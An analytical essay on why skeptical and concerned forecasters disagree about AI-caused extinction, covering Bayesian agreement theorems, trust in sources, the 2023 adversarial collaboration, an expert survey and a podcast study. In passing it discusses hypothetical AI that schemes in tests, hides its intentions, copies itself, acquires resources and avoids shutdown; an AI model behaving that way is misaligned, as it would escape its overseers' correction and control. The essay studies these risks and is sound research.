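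Glaeser and Sunstein (2013), in *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?*, use the term "asymmetric Bayesianism" for cases where the same information has opposite effects on people with opposite convictions. Psychologists have often taken this pattern as a sign of irrationality, but Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that correct updating requires it in some cases. Their result doesn't establish that any particular pair of forecasters is reasoning correctly, since biased people can produce the same pattern.

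### What the agreement theorems assume

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two such people with the same priors must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

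People who have seen different evidence can reach agreement by sharing their probabilities instead of the evidence itself. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who saw heads gives heads a two-thirds chance on the next toss, and the one who saw tails gives it one third. Once they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both go back to one half.

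Aumann's two people have the same priors, which include how probable each piece of evidence is under each possibility as well as the starting forecast, so they also agree on their likelihood ratios. From results like this one, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their forecasts after reading other teams' forecasts, so they can't all have been Bayesians who had a common prior and knew this about one another, but the theorem doesn't show which assumption failed. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) identify the assumption of identical priors as the problematic one. They also observe that people often still disagree about a project's value after a thorough briefing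 and a joint discussion.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who start with different priors and watch the same stream of observations indefinitely. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will become practically identical. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states and proves the theorem. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, paraphrases the condition as the two people being rational "and not too opinionated".

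QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by expecting heads on 11% of tosses and the other on 89%. After 600 tosses, their estimates of the chance of heads on the next toss differ by about one percentage point. If one had been certain that the coin was fair and the other that it landed heads 60% of the time, no number of tosses would have changed either one's mind.

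Most people who argue about AI would meet the theorem's condition of not being too opinionated, since even the skeptics' forecast of 0.12% is above zero. But the theorem sets no deadline, so forecasts might merge only long after 2100. It also applies to forecasts of the evidence itself, and two people can agree completely about next year's test results and safety incidents while disagreeing about what they imply for human survival.

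Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, based their result on this gap between predicting signals and knowing what they mean. Earlier theorems on how Bayesians come to agree about a fact assumed that everyone knows how likely each signal is under each possible answer. The three economists examined what happens when people are slightly unsure of these probabilities.

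Their central example can be applied to a long series of safety tests, each with an alarming or reassuring result. The first forecaster expects 75% of the results to be alarming if AI is dangerous and 25% if it is safe. The second expects 76% and 24%. Each forecaster is nearly certain that their own figures are right to within a fraction of a percentage point, but allows a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any share of alarming results is equally likely.

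After an enormous number of tests, the share settles at 75%. The first forecaster becomes almost sure that AI is dangerous. The second expected 76% or 24%, and after this many tests a difference of one percentage point is far too large to be chance, so she concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to her prior. If the two started at one third and two thirds, they will end at least about a third apart whatever share the tests settle at. Both can foresee this, and each expects with near certainty to learn the truth while the other fails to.

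Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which people know what the signals mean, some vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about that meaning has this effect. They don't prove that every small amount does. In one family of cases, agreement survives if the uncertainty has thin tails, like a normal distribution. It fails if the tails are fat, meaning that people keep appreciable probability on shares far from the expected one. Even when agreement fails, opinions can stay close for a long time before they separate.

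The example looks contrived because it depends on a one-point difference and nearly perfect confidence, but the general point is easier to accept. The paper describes a university president deciding on a promotion. The candidate's department has told her that a certain journal prints only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress her and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt the department's claim. Similarly, if every AI system in every laboratory test turned out to be scheming, some people would raise their forecasts of doom and others would start to doubt the tests.

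Forecasters are very unsure what a laboratory result about AI implies for human survival. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, that much uncertainty about the signals leads to some permanent disagreement in nearly every case.

### Trust in the source

People usually learn about evidence from someone else, and they may not trust that person equally. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed this in his book *Probability Theory* (2003), in a passage that *converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces. He pointed out that when someone reports an experiment, the audience learns only that a person has claimed a result. Scientists agree quickly because they trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, whereas in politics hardly anyone trusts the people who do the reporting.

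*Aumann's Agreement Revisited* quotes his worked example. A Mr N goes on television to say that a common drug is unsafe. Before the broadcast, Mr A and Mr C are both 90% sure that the drug is safe, and Mr B is 10% sure. All three think Mr N would certainly make the claim if the drug were dangerous, but they disagree about how likely he would be to make it if the drug were safe. A puts the chance at 1%, B at 30%, and C, who thinks Mr N is a troublemaker, at 99%. After the broadcast, A's confidence that the drug is safe falls to 8%, B's to 3%, and C's only to 89.9%. A stops taking the drug while C continues, although they had agreed exactly about its safety before the broadcast.

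Jaynes also held that a claim can backfire, making listeners less likely to believe it, if they think deception is more probable than the claim itself. A reader commenting on the passage objected that even a dishonest person is usually a little more likely to say something if it is true. The objection holds for the drug, since none of the three viewers moves away from the claim. A report backfires only if the audience thinks the source is more likely to make it when it is false, as when a company advertises a product's safety only after discovering a fault.

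Henderson and Gebharter later explored a Bayesian model in which people's opinions on a question don't affect how they treat the evidence. People still polarised when they disagreed about how reliable the sources were. Much of the evidence on AI risk comes from AI companies and from researchers who already worry about that risk, so a skeptic can react as Mr C does without holding any unusual theory of evidence.

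Distrust can also extend to another person's reasoning. *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* gives another example, in which two people each consult a 99% accurate source about a coin toss and get different answers. Each starts out thinking it 80% likely that the other is rational on the subject. If the other is irrational, each expects them to give the same answer whatever the evidence. After comparing answers, each raises their estimate of the chance that they are wrong from 1% to about 5%, and of the chance that the other is irrational from 20% to 93%. Forecasters at 20% and 0.12% could easily do much the same.

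A commenter on that example asked whether this leaves the same puzzle unsolved, since opinions about who is trustworthy should converge too. They should, if people can check the source. A and C could look up Mr N's earlier claims and see how many turned out to be true. Nobody can check a source's claims about extinction this way, so forecasters have to judge the source by its record on other subjects, if they think that record is relevant.

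### What a likelihood ratio can't represent

A ratio near 1 describes many disputes about method well. The forecaster from the earlier example who refuses to multiply six steps together can treat the argument as evidence and ask how much likelier clever people are to produce a persuasive six-step case for doom if doom is coming than if it isn't. If he thinks they could produce one either way, his ratio is close to 1, and strengthening the fourth step won't change his mind. This turns his refusal on principle into an estimate that other people can question.

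But forecasters can have different ratios without disagreeing about method. In the quiet-year case, they accepted the same rule and the same three conditional probabilities. Their ratios differed only because they disagreed about whether dangerous AI would hide its intentions. That is a question about AI, and experiments on how systems behave when they think nobody is watching could help answer it. As in the earlier test, we can suppose such facts settled and attribute any remaining difference in the ratios to method.

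A Bayesian can consistently describe the remaining disagreement as a difference in priors too. Each person would have a prior over combinations of claims, such as "AI is dangerous and laboratory tests reveal it" and "AI is safe and laboratory tests are alarming anyway". But describing the dispute this way doesn't make it easier to settle. Evidence can separate two combinations only if they imply different observations, and these two may not until it is too late.

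The model fails for a person who doesn't accept Bayesian updating. *Probability Theory*, Baierlein's (2004) review of Jaynes's book, divides probability theorists into those who take probabilities to be frequencies and those who take them to be degrees of belief. A strict frequentist thinks a one-off extinction has no probability, and so has no old odds to multiply.

Someone who doesn't state a probability of doom can still use evidence. *Statistics, Foundations of* describes the significance tests of the statistician R. A. Fisher, in which a result counts against a hypothesis if it would be very improbable if the hypothesis were true. Such a person could use this kind of test to reject the hypothesis that AI is safe.

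A person who rejects the framework should not be recorded as having a likelihood ratio of 1, because that ratio expresses an opinion they don't hold, that the finding is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true. Someone with that opinion and a 0.12% prior would keep betting at 0.12%, while the person who rejects the framework would decline the bet. One can argue with the person who accepts the bet about how often safe systems would fail a test, but with the person who declines it only about whether to use this kind of probability at all.

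People who state probabilities don't always update by Bayes' rule either. In 2023, the concerned group changed its answers after more time to think, without any new evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't cover such a change, because it describes an ideal reasoner who has already thought everything through.

### Where priors come from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people with different priors must also, if they are consistent, disagree about how they got those priors. He disagrees with the common view that argument stops at priors, so that if one person starts at 20% and another at 0.12%, neither owes anyone an explanation.

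Hanson starts with cases in which learning where a belief came from seems to undermine it. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you think so, it would be odd to stay convinced. It seems equally hard to defend being more optimistic than your sister only because you inherited a different gene.

To make this exact, Hanson imagines each person at an earlier moment, before having any ordinary beliefs and before knowing which prior they will get. The person has a "pre-prior", which covers both how the world might be and how nature might hand out priors. Hanson then requires the two to fit together, a condition he calls pre-rationality:

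pre-prior probability of an event, given the priors that everyone received = own prior probability of the event.

So a person's prior should be what they would have arrived at by starting from the pre-prior and learning who received which prior.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite or finite. If the first believes that their priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe, then learning who got which prior tells him nothing about its size, and pre-rationality requires the two priors to be the same. To keep a different prior, each astronomer has to believe that the process that produced his own prior made it correlate with the size of the universe, and that the other's prior correlates with the size only through its correlation with his own. Ordinary genetics gives neither of them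 a reason to believe this.

As with the astronomers, the skeptic has to explain why whatever produced the 0.12% forecast was sensitive to the real danger from AI and whatever produced the 20% forecast was not. Both forecasts have possible explanations that people can investigate. The skeptics' sense of how fast the world changes may come from years of answering questions about the next few months, when little usually changes. Many of the concerned may have been worried before they became experts. The tournament experts' ties to effective altruism are consistent with this but don't establish it. In Hanson's scheme, years of studying AI can't justify a prior, because anything a person has learned counts as information they could share.

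The argument has had little influence. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post written twelve years after the argument was published, Hanson counted 17 citations. One reason to resist it is that nobody has ever been in the imagined earlier person's position, and it isn't obvious that a rational person has to be consistent with beliefs they never held. Another is that all justification stops somewhere. Someone who learns that luck shaped their starting assumptions has to use some of those assumptions to decide what to replace them with.

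Hanson doesn't assume that everyone has the same pre-prior, so two people can satisfy his pre-rationality condition and still disagree, provided they also disagree about where their priors came from. That dispute is easier to make progress on, because evidence about upbringing, training and who enters which profession is available now. But if the skeptic and the concerned forecaster both accepted that they got their priors by luck, pre-rationality would require them to share a prior but wouldn't determine which one.

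## What studies of disagreeing forecasters have found

The most direct evidence on how much of the gap comes from method is the 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that could change one side's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned and skeptical groups how likely catastrophe was and how their answers would change if particular events happened by 2030. A survey of AI experts and an analysis of podcast interviews also examine the disagreement.

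### How the 2023 study worked

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The organisers found the concerned participants with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the two groups were not simply good forecasters and AI specialists.

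The project ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The median skeptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast of catastrophe.

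Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for about an hour's work each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each person's implied forecast of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. They published their full account in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

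Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 dropped by five percentage points, from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median hardly moved, starting at 0.10% and ending at 0.12%. At the start, the skeptics' forecasts ranged from one in a billion to 3%, and the concerned group's from 4% to 65%, so the most worried skeptic was much closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to some other skeptics.

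### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not properly engaged with each other's arguments. Some readers of the 2022 results had suspected this, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought many tournament participants had hardly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before.

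At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers largely matched. Concerned participants knew, for example, that skeptics thought killing everyone would be hard, and skeptics knew that concerned participants expected commercial pressure to make companies careless. But skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to list, as a top argument for concern, that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. That is a reason to take precautions, not a reason to raise a forecast from 0.1% to 20%.

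A person can also list someone's arguments without understanding them well, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood theirs. The researchers call their evidence against this first explanation moderate, which seems right.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, so even the small convergence came partly from the news. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument about the risk itself, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

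Small shifts are normal in this kind of project. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Many came away with a more detailed view of the problem, and one said that people "just open [their minds] a little wider." But the scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, even though they had produced new data together, which the forecasters in 2023 could not do for a question about 2100.

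### What a question about 2030 could settle

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should roughly agree about how likely catastrophe is once both suppose the same things have happened.

To test this, the researchers calculated how much learning the answer to each question would change a person's own forecast on average (its value of information), and how much it would change the disagreement between two people (its value of discrimination). The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Some version of this question was expected to produce the most convergence for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and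 one concerned participant.

Blake, the skeptic who distrusted theory, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the pair in the middle of the range. Yael put the probability of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake put it at 0.20%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Yael thought the finding was 31.5% likely and Blake thought it was 15% likely, and the researchers combined these into a compromise figure of 22%. Weighting the two gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

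One of the strongest questions in the study would close about 5% of the gap between Yael and Blake, and only if nothing alarming turned up. That result depends heavily on the compromise figure, which lowers Yael's average forecast because Blake's doubts give more weight to the reassuring outcome. Yael can't consistently expect her own forecast to fall on average, so if she uses her own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The same question would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Riley, who thought the finding 55% likely, and the skeptic Flint, who gave it 1%.

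Participants expected many popular topics to be less informative. The median participant in each group expected to learn nothing about extinction from whether the US economy grows by 4% a year, or from whether the government makes companies test AI systems before deploying them.

Factual disagreement could account for more than 5% of the gap. The researchers asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together could shift forecasts far more than one. The questions also cover only seven years of a 77-year forecast. And a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect to move much, because a greater than 10% chance of ending up above 1% would imply a current forecast above 0.1%.

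### A demonstration and a theoretical solution

We can learn more about the kind of disagreement from how people would respond if an event happened than from the expected change. The table shows the median answers for five of the questions. The starting medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / skeptics | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens: concerned / skeptics | If it doesn't: concerned / skeptics |
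|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% / 5% | 10% / 0.05% | 25.8% / 0.11% |

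(Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe one person and its numbers need not average out to the starting forecast.)

The groups disagreed about whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities, with a median probability of 1% among the skeptics and 25% in the other group. If evaluators did find them, the median skeptic would raise their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten. The skeptics therefore accepted that such a finding would be strong evidence but doubted that it would come. That part of the dispute is object-level, and METR's results up to 2030 will help to settle it.

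After the demonstration, the skeptics would still be at 1% and the concerned group at about 25%. The concerned group's median would hardly move because its members disagreed about what the finding would mean. Xander would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner than he had thought, while Zoe would become a little less worried because the finding would show that evaluators were good enough to catch such behaviour.

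Both groups gave the theoretical solution a 5% chance of happening, but they disagreed about what it would imply. If it happened, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about one sixteenth, while the skeptics' median would stay the same.

The question requires only an argument, a solution "in principle" that most people who have thought carefully about it agree should work, and nobody has to build or test anything. People who came to fear AI through a theoretical argument have good reason to relax if a better one removes the danger, while those who gave the first argument almost no weight have little reason to give weight to the second. One would expect this difference if the camps disagree about whether theory is evidence, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite it as an example of the concerned group's greater reliance on theoretical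 arguments.

They also point to another explanation. A panel of experts chosen by the concerned group was to decide whether the solution counted. A skeptic could believe that a real solution would make the world much safer and still doubt that this panel would recognise one. The dispute would then be about the reliability of a source, like the one over Mr N and the drug. The question can't separate the two explanations. Using a panel chosen jointly by both camps would have separated them better.

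A question without such a panel gives the methodological reading a little support. Participants considered a language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, as shown by both adversarial tests and solid theoretical reasoning. The concerned group's median would fall to 8%, and several participants said the theoretical reasoning was what reassured them. The skeptics' median would again stay at 0.10%, but they may have thought that violent text has little to do with extinction.

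The skeptics also worried about different dangers than the concerned group did. When the researchers asked separately about ways AI might cause extinction by 2100, the skeptics' median forecasts were 0.03% for people deliberately using AI to cause it, 0.02% for AI causing it intentionally and 0.01% for AI causing it by accident. The concerned group's medians were 0.5%, 12% and 3%. Solving alignment would remove most of the risk the concerned group forecast, but it wouldn't stop people from misusing aligned AI. A skeptic with these median forecasts who fully trusted the solution would therefore cut their total by about half.

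A cut of that size would have shown up in the skeptics' median, which does halve, to 0.05%, if AI investment collapses. So the difference in what the forecasters feared explains why the skeptics would respond less, but not why their median wouldn't change at all.

However, the median makes the skeptics look more stubborn than they were. The median value of information for the question about a theoretical solution was above zero, so at least half of the skeptics who answered would have changed their forecasts slightly after such a solution. That value was only about 0.01% of what a skeptic would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The answers suggest that the groups disagreed about how much weight to give theory, but they were ten-minute forecasts and are weak evidence for how much of the gap this disagreement explains.

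### Whose change of mind would count

The most informative question to be settled by 2030 was, for each group, whether people like themselves would change their minds. Those people were superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group.

Some of this apparent loyalty to one's own side follows from who took part. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, so asking them what they would think if the typical superforecaster became much more worried is close to asking what they would think if they became much more worried themselves. Anyone ought to find such a change in their own view informative.

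The skeptics' indifference to whether alignment researchers change their minds is better evidence of a dispute about method. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. One of them, Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure a change in their views should affect his. But he added that it would depend on why they had changed their minds, so some evidence might still persuade him. Of all the questions, this one would widen the gap most, by about 10% for the median pair, mostly because the concerned would become more worried if the researchers did not change their minds.

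The distrust was not equal, since the concerned group gave the other side's authorities some weight. Its median forecast would be 28% if superforecasters became more worried and about 17% if they didn't.

### Disagreements about the longer term

The third explanation was that the groups had different expectations about AI after 2030. Strong evidence on this point favours an object-level reading of the disagreement.

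Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the median skeptic giving a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never".

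The skeptics expected such a long delay because they thought that the last few percent of tasks might stay hard to automate for a long time, as with self-driving cars, and that AI would need robots to gain power over the physical world, which are much harder to build than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. Concerned participants replied that AI could act through people or computer networks without robots, and that human-level AI would speed up its own improvement. These are claims about machines and economies, and evidence on most of them will arrive well before 2100.

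The groups also disagreed about what goals advanced AI would have. Concerned participants expected many different goals to lead to the same dangerous sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, a tendency that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Skeptics replied that few of the goals an AI could have would require killing everyone, and that violence and deception have serious drawbacks. This dispute is also about facts, but it is partly about method. Several skeptics said theory could show that such behaviour was possible, but not that it was likely.

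A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
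| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' periods add up to more than 30% because these too are separate medians.)

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks when forecasts cover longer periods and a broader set of harms. The table suggests that most of the reduction came from broadening the set of harms. The groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Their forecasts for the broader set by 2100 differed by a factor of less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced that factor to 1.3.

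The two groups also feared different outcomes, even where their totals were closer. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a collapse in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%, and this outcome could make up half of the skeptics' total for the century. The groups' estimates of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of 600. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, so the gap does not come mainly from the possibility that scattered survivors would keep a catastrophe from counting as extinction.

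The skeptics do not seem to have rejected all forecasting of distant events, since they gave dates and put substantial probabilities on disasters centuries away. Many participants in both groups did warn that such forecasts are very uncertain.

Answers to another long-run question resemble the quiet-year example, in which people read the same event differently without disputing the method. The researchers asked what participants would conclude if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Within the concerned group, five would become more worried and six less. Some participants thought such growth would mean AI was becoming dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

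### Differences in worldview

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about matters more fundamental than AI, such as how much weight to give a theoretical argument with several steps and which claim was the extraordinary one. This finding is the closest to a meta-level disagreement, but it is also the least well measured, because it rests mostly on what participants wrote and said, plus a few conditional forecasts such as those on the theoretical solution.

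The failure of the short-term questions to resolve the disagreement does not show that forecasters disagree about valid reasoning. Two people who still disagree after supposing that METR has found dangerous abilities may disagree about whether theory is evidence, or about how hard it will be to build robots in 2070.

The study also left out people in the middle, because the organisers picked skeptics with forecasts under 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to be above 10%. Someone who trusts theoretical arguments but forecasts 0.5%, or who distrusts them but forecasts 15%, would be especially useful for separating disagreement about reasoning from disagreement about conclusions. With only 11 people in each group, few such people were likely to be included by chance, and the results for many questions were too close together to rank reliably.

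Disagreement about method may not cause disagreement about forecasts, even where the two are correlated. The researchers listed personality and social incentives among the possible sources of the forecasters' disagreement. A calm person with calm colleagues might settle on a low forecast first and only then come to see long arguments for doom as unreliable. An anxious person might start with a high forecast and then find the same arguments convincing. The two would really disagree about method, but resolving that disagreement might not change either forecast.

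### A survey of 111 AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of a broader group of AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and around a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship.

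Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that AI researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Because these are all beliefs about AI or about priorities, they show a pattern in the disagreement but not whether respondents reached their beliefs by different methods.

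One survey researcher attributes the disagreement to a gap in knowledge. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Those who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Among people with little knowledge of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject.

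The evidence that unfamiliarity is the main cause of the disagreement is weak. If it were the main cause, teaching should reduce the disagreement, and the dispute would be neither deep nor methodological. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risk implausible have less reason to read about it. And the skeptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject without becoming noticeably more worried.

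Field also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings: a piece on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of the near future, or an ordinary news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people reached this last part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of how studying the subject in depth would change opinions.

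He compares the two outlooks to a distinction drawn by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an "engineering" approach extrapolate from problems in present systems, while those who take a "philosophy" approach use thought experiments about the limits of very advanced ones. The approaches differ in method, but none of the nine statements that respondents rated was about method. A few of their written comments show the difference more clearly. One respondent complained that a reading's author had extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A survey that asked everyone to rate such objections could show how common they are.

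### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find where the two contradicted each other. If resolving one contradiction would also resolve another, they counted only the first, more basic one as a root of the disagreement.

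Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots and forecasts another 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Claims about present or past facts made up 19% and value judgments 11%, both below their share. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* traced the dispute over existential risk to causal premises about design and emergence. One side sees AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, and the other thinks its behaviour emerges in ways nobody can foresee.

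This seems to contradict the methodological reading, since causal claims and forecasts are object-level. But the researchers allowed only five types of premise (facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments), none of which covers claims about how one should reason. If a model proposed another type, a checking program sent the output back for repair. A guest's claim that long theoretical arguments can't support a forecast would therefore have been classified as one of the five types or left out.

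Yann LeCun argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, while Roman Yampolskiy argued that extinction leaves no second chance. Koçak and colleagues classify the question of whether the historical pattern applies to unrecoverable risks as factual. But the two men could agree about every past technology and its countermeasures and still disagree about whether those cases are a guide to AI, so their dispute is at least partly about which reference class to use.

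Koçak and colleagues say that the 2023 study reached the same conclusion as theirs, that the disagreement comes from causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict. The two studies do agree that the camps share the same basic values, in that neither side thinks extinction would be acceptable. But ruling out a moral conflict doesn't rule out a dispute over method. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests that the extraction captured what guests said well, but doesn't test whether five types are enough.

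Disagreement about valid reasoning doesn't explain all of the optimism on the podcast. LeCun's case for low risk is a theoretical argument with several steps. He predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as capable as any AI trying to manipulate them, that it will filter out the manipulation as a spam filter does, and that new advances will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Most of this has not yet been observed. Other optimists on the podcast argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution. These optimists use the same kind of reasoning as the pessimists but reach a different conclusion, so the two sides disagree mostly about the world. Blake and Gus made low forecasts because they distrust that kind of reasoning, so an experiment or argument that answered LeCun might not persuade them at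 all.

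## Whether to forecast from past cases or from step-by-step argument

Blake's distrust of theories about the future is close to what forecasters call the outside view, starting from how often something happened in similar cases and adjusting for the case at hand. LeCun argues for low risk from an inside view, which means reasoning from how the thing itself works. Either approach can also produce a high estimate of the risk.

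The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the difference with a school curriculum he had helped write. He and his colleagues guessed from their own plans and progress that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. The expert had known this record but hadn't thought of it when he made his own guess.

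He could remember teams that had done nearly the same job, but someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to decide what counts as a similar case.

### Rival reference classes

Rosenberg and colleagues list several classes of past cases that came up in the 2023 study, including earlier scares about technology (such as Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began), the Industrial Revolution, and species that died out after humans arrived.

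No technology scare on record ended with the destruction of humanity. That doesn't make the probability zero, and the number one gets depends on what one counts. Under a traditional rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after n harmless cases the chance that the next one is harmful is 1/(n + 2). With 20 serious scares on the list, the answer is 4.5%. With 1,000 inventions of every kind, it is 0.1%. (Any such list will be free of extinctions, because nobody could compile it after one.)

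The Industrial Revolution transformed most kinds of work within a few generations, and the population grew greatly. Someone who forecasts from this case would expect AI to cause enormous upheaval but not extinction.

The arrival of humans is the past case that suggests the worst outcome. But cockroaches did well, and Blake asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last one. The extinction rate is high if a forecaster counts only species like mammoths, and much lower if the forecaster counts all species. Teshi, a concerned participant, used the comparison to predict that humans would lose control, arguing that they now shape most of the planet's surface more than other mammals do and that much more capable AI would take over that position.

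AI fits each of these classes in one respect, as a technology, a boost to production, or a rival intelligence. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics knew that no reference class is perfect and that major changes sometimes happen quickly. The concerned group knew that many people had predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out not to matter much.

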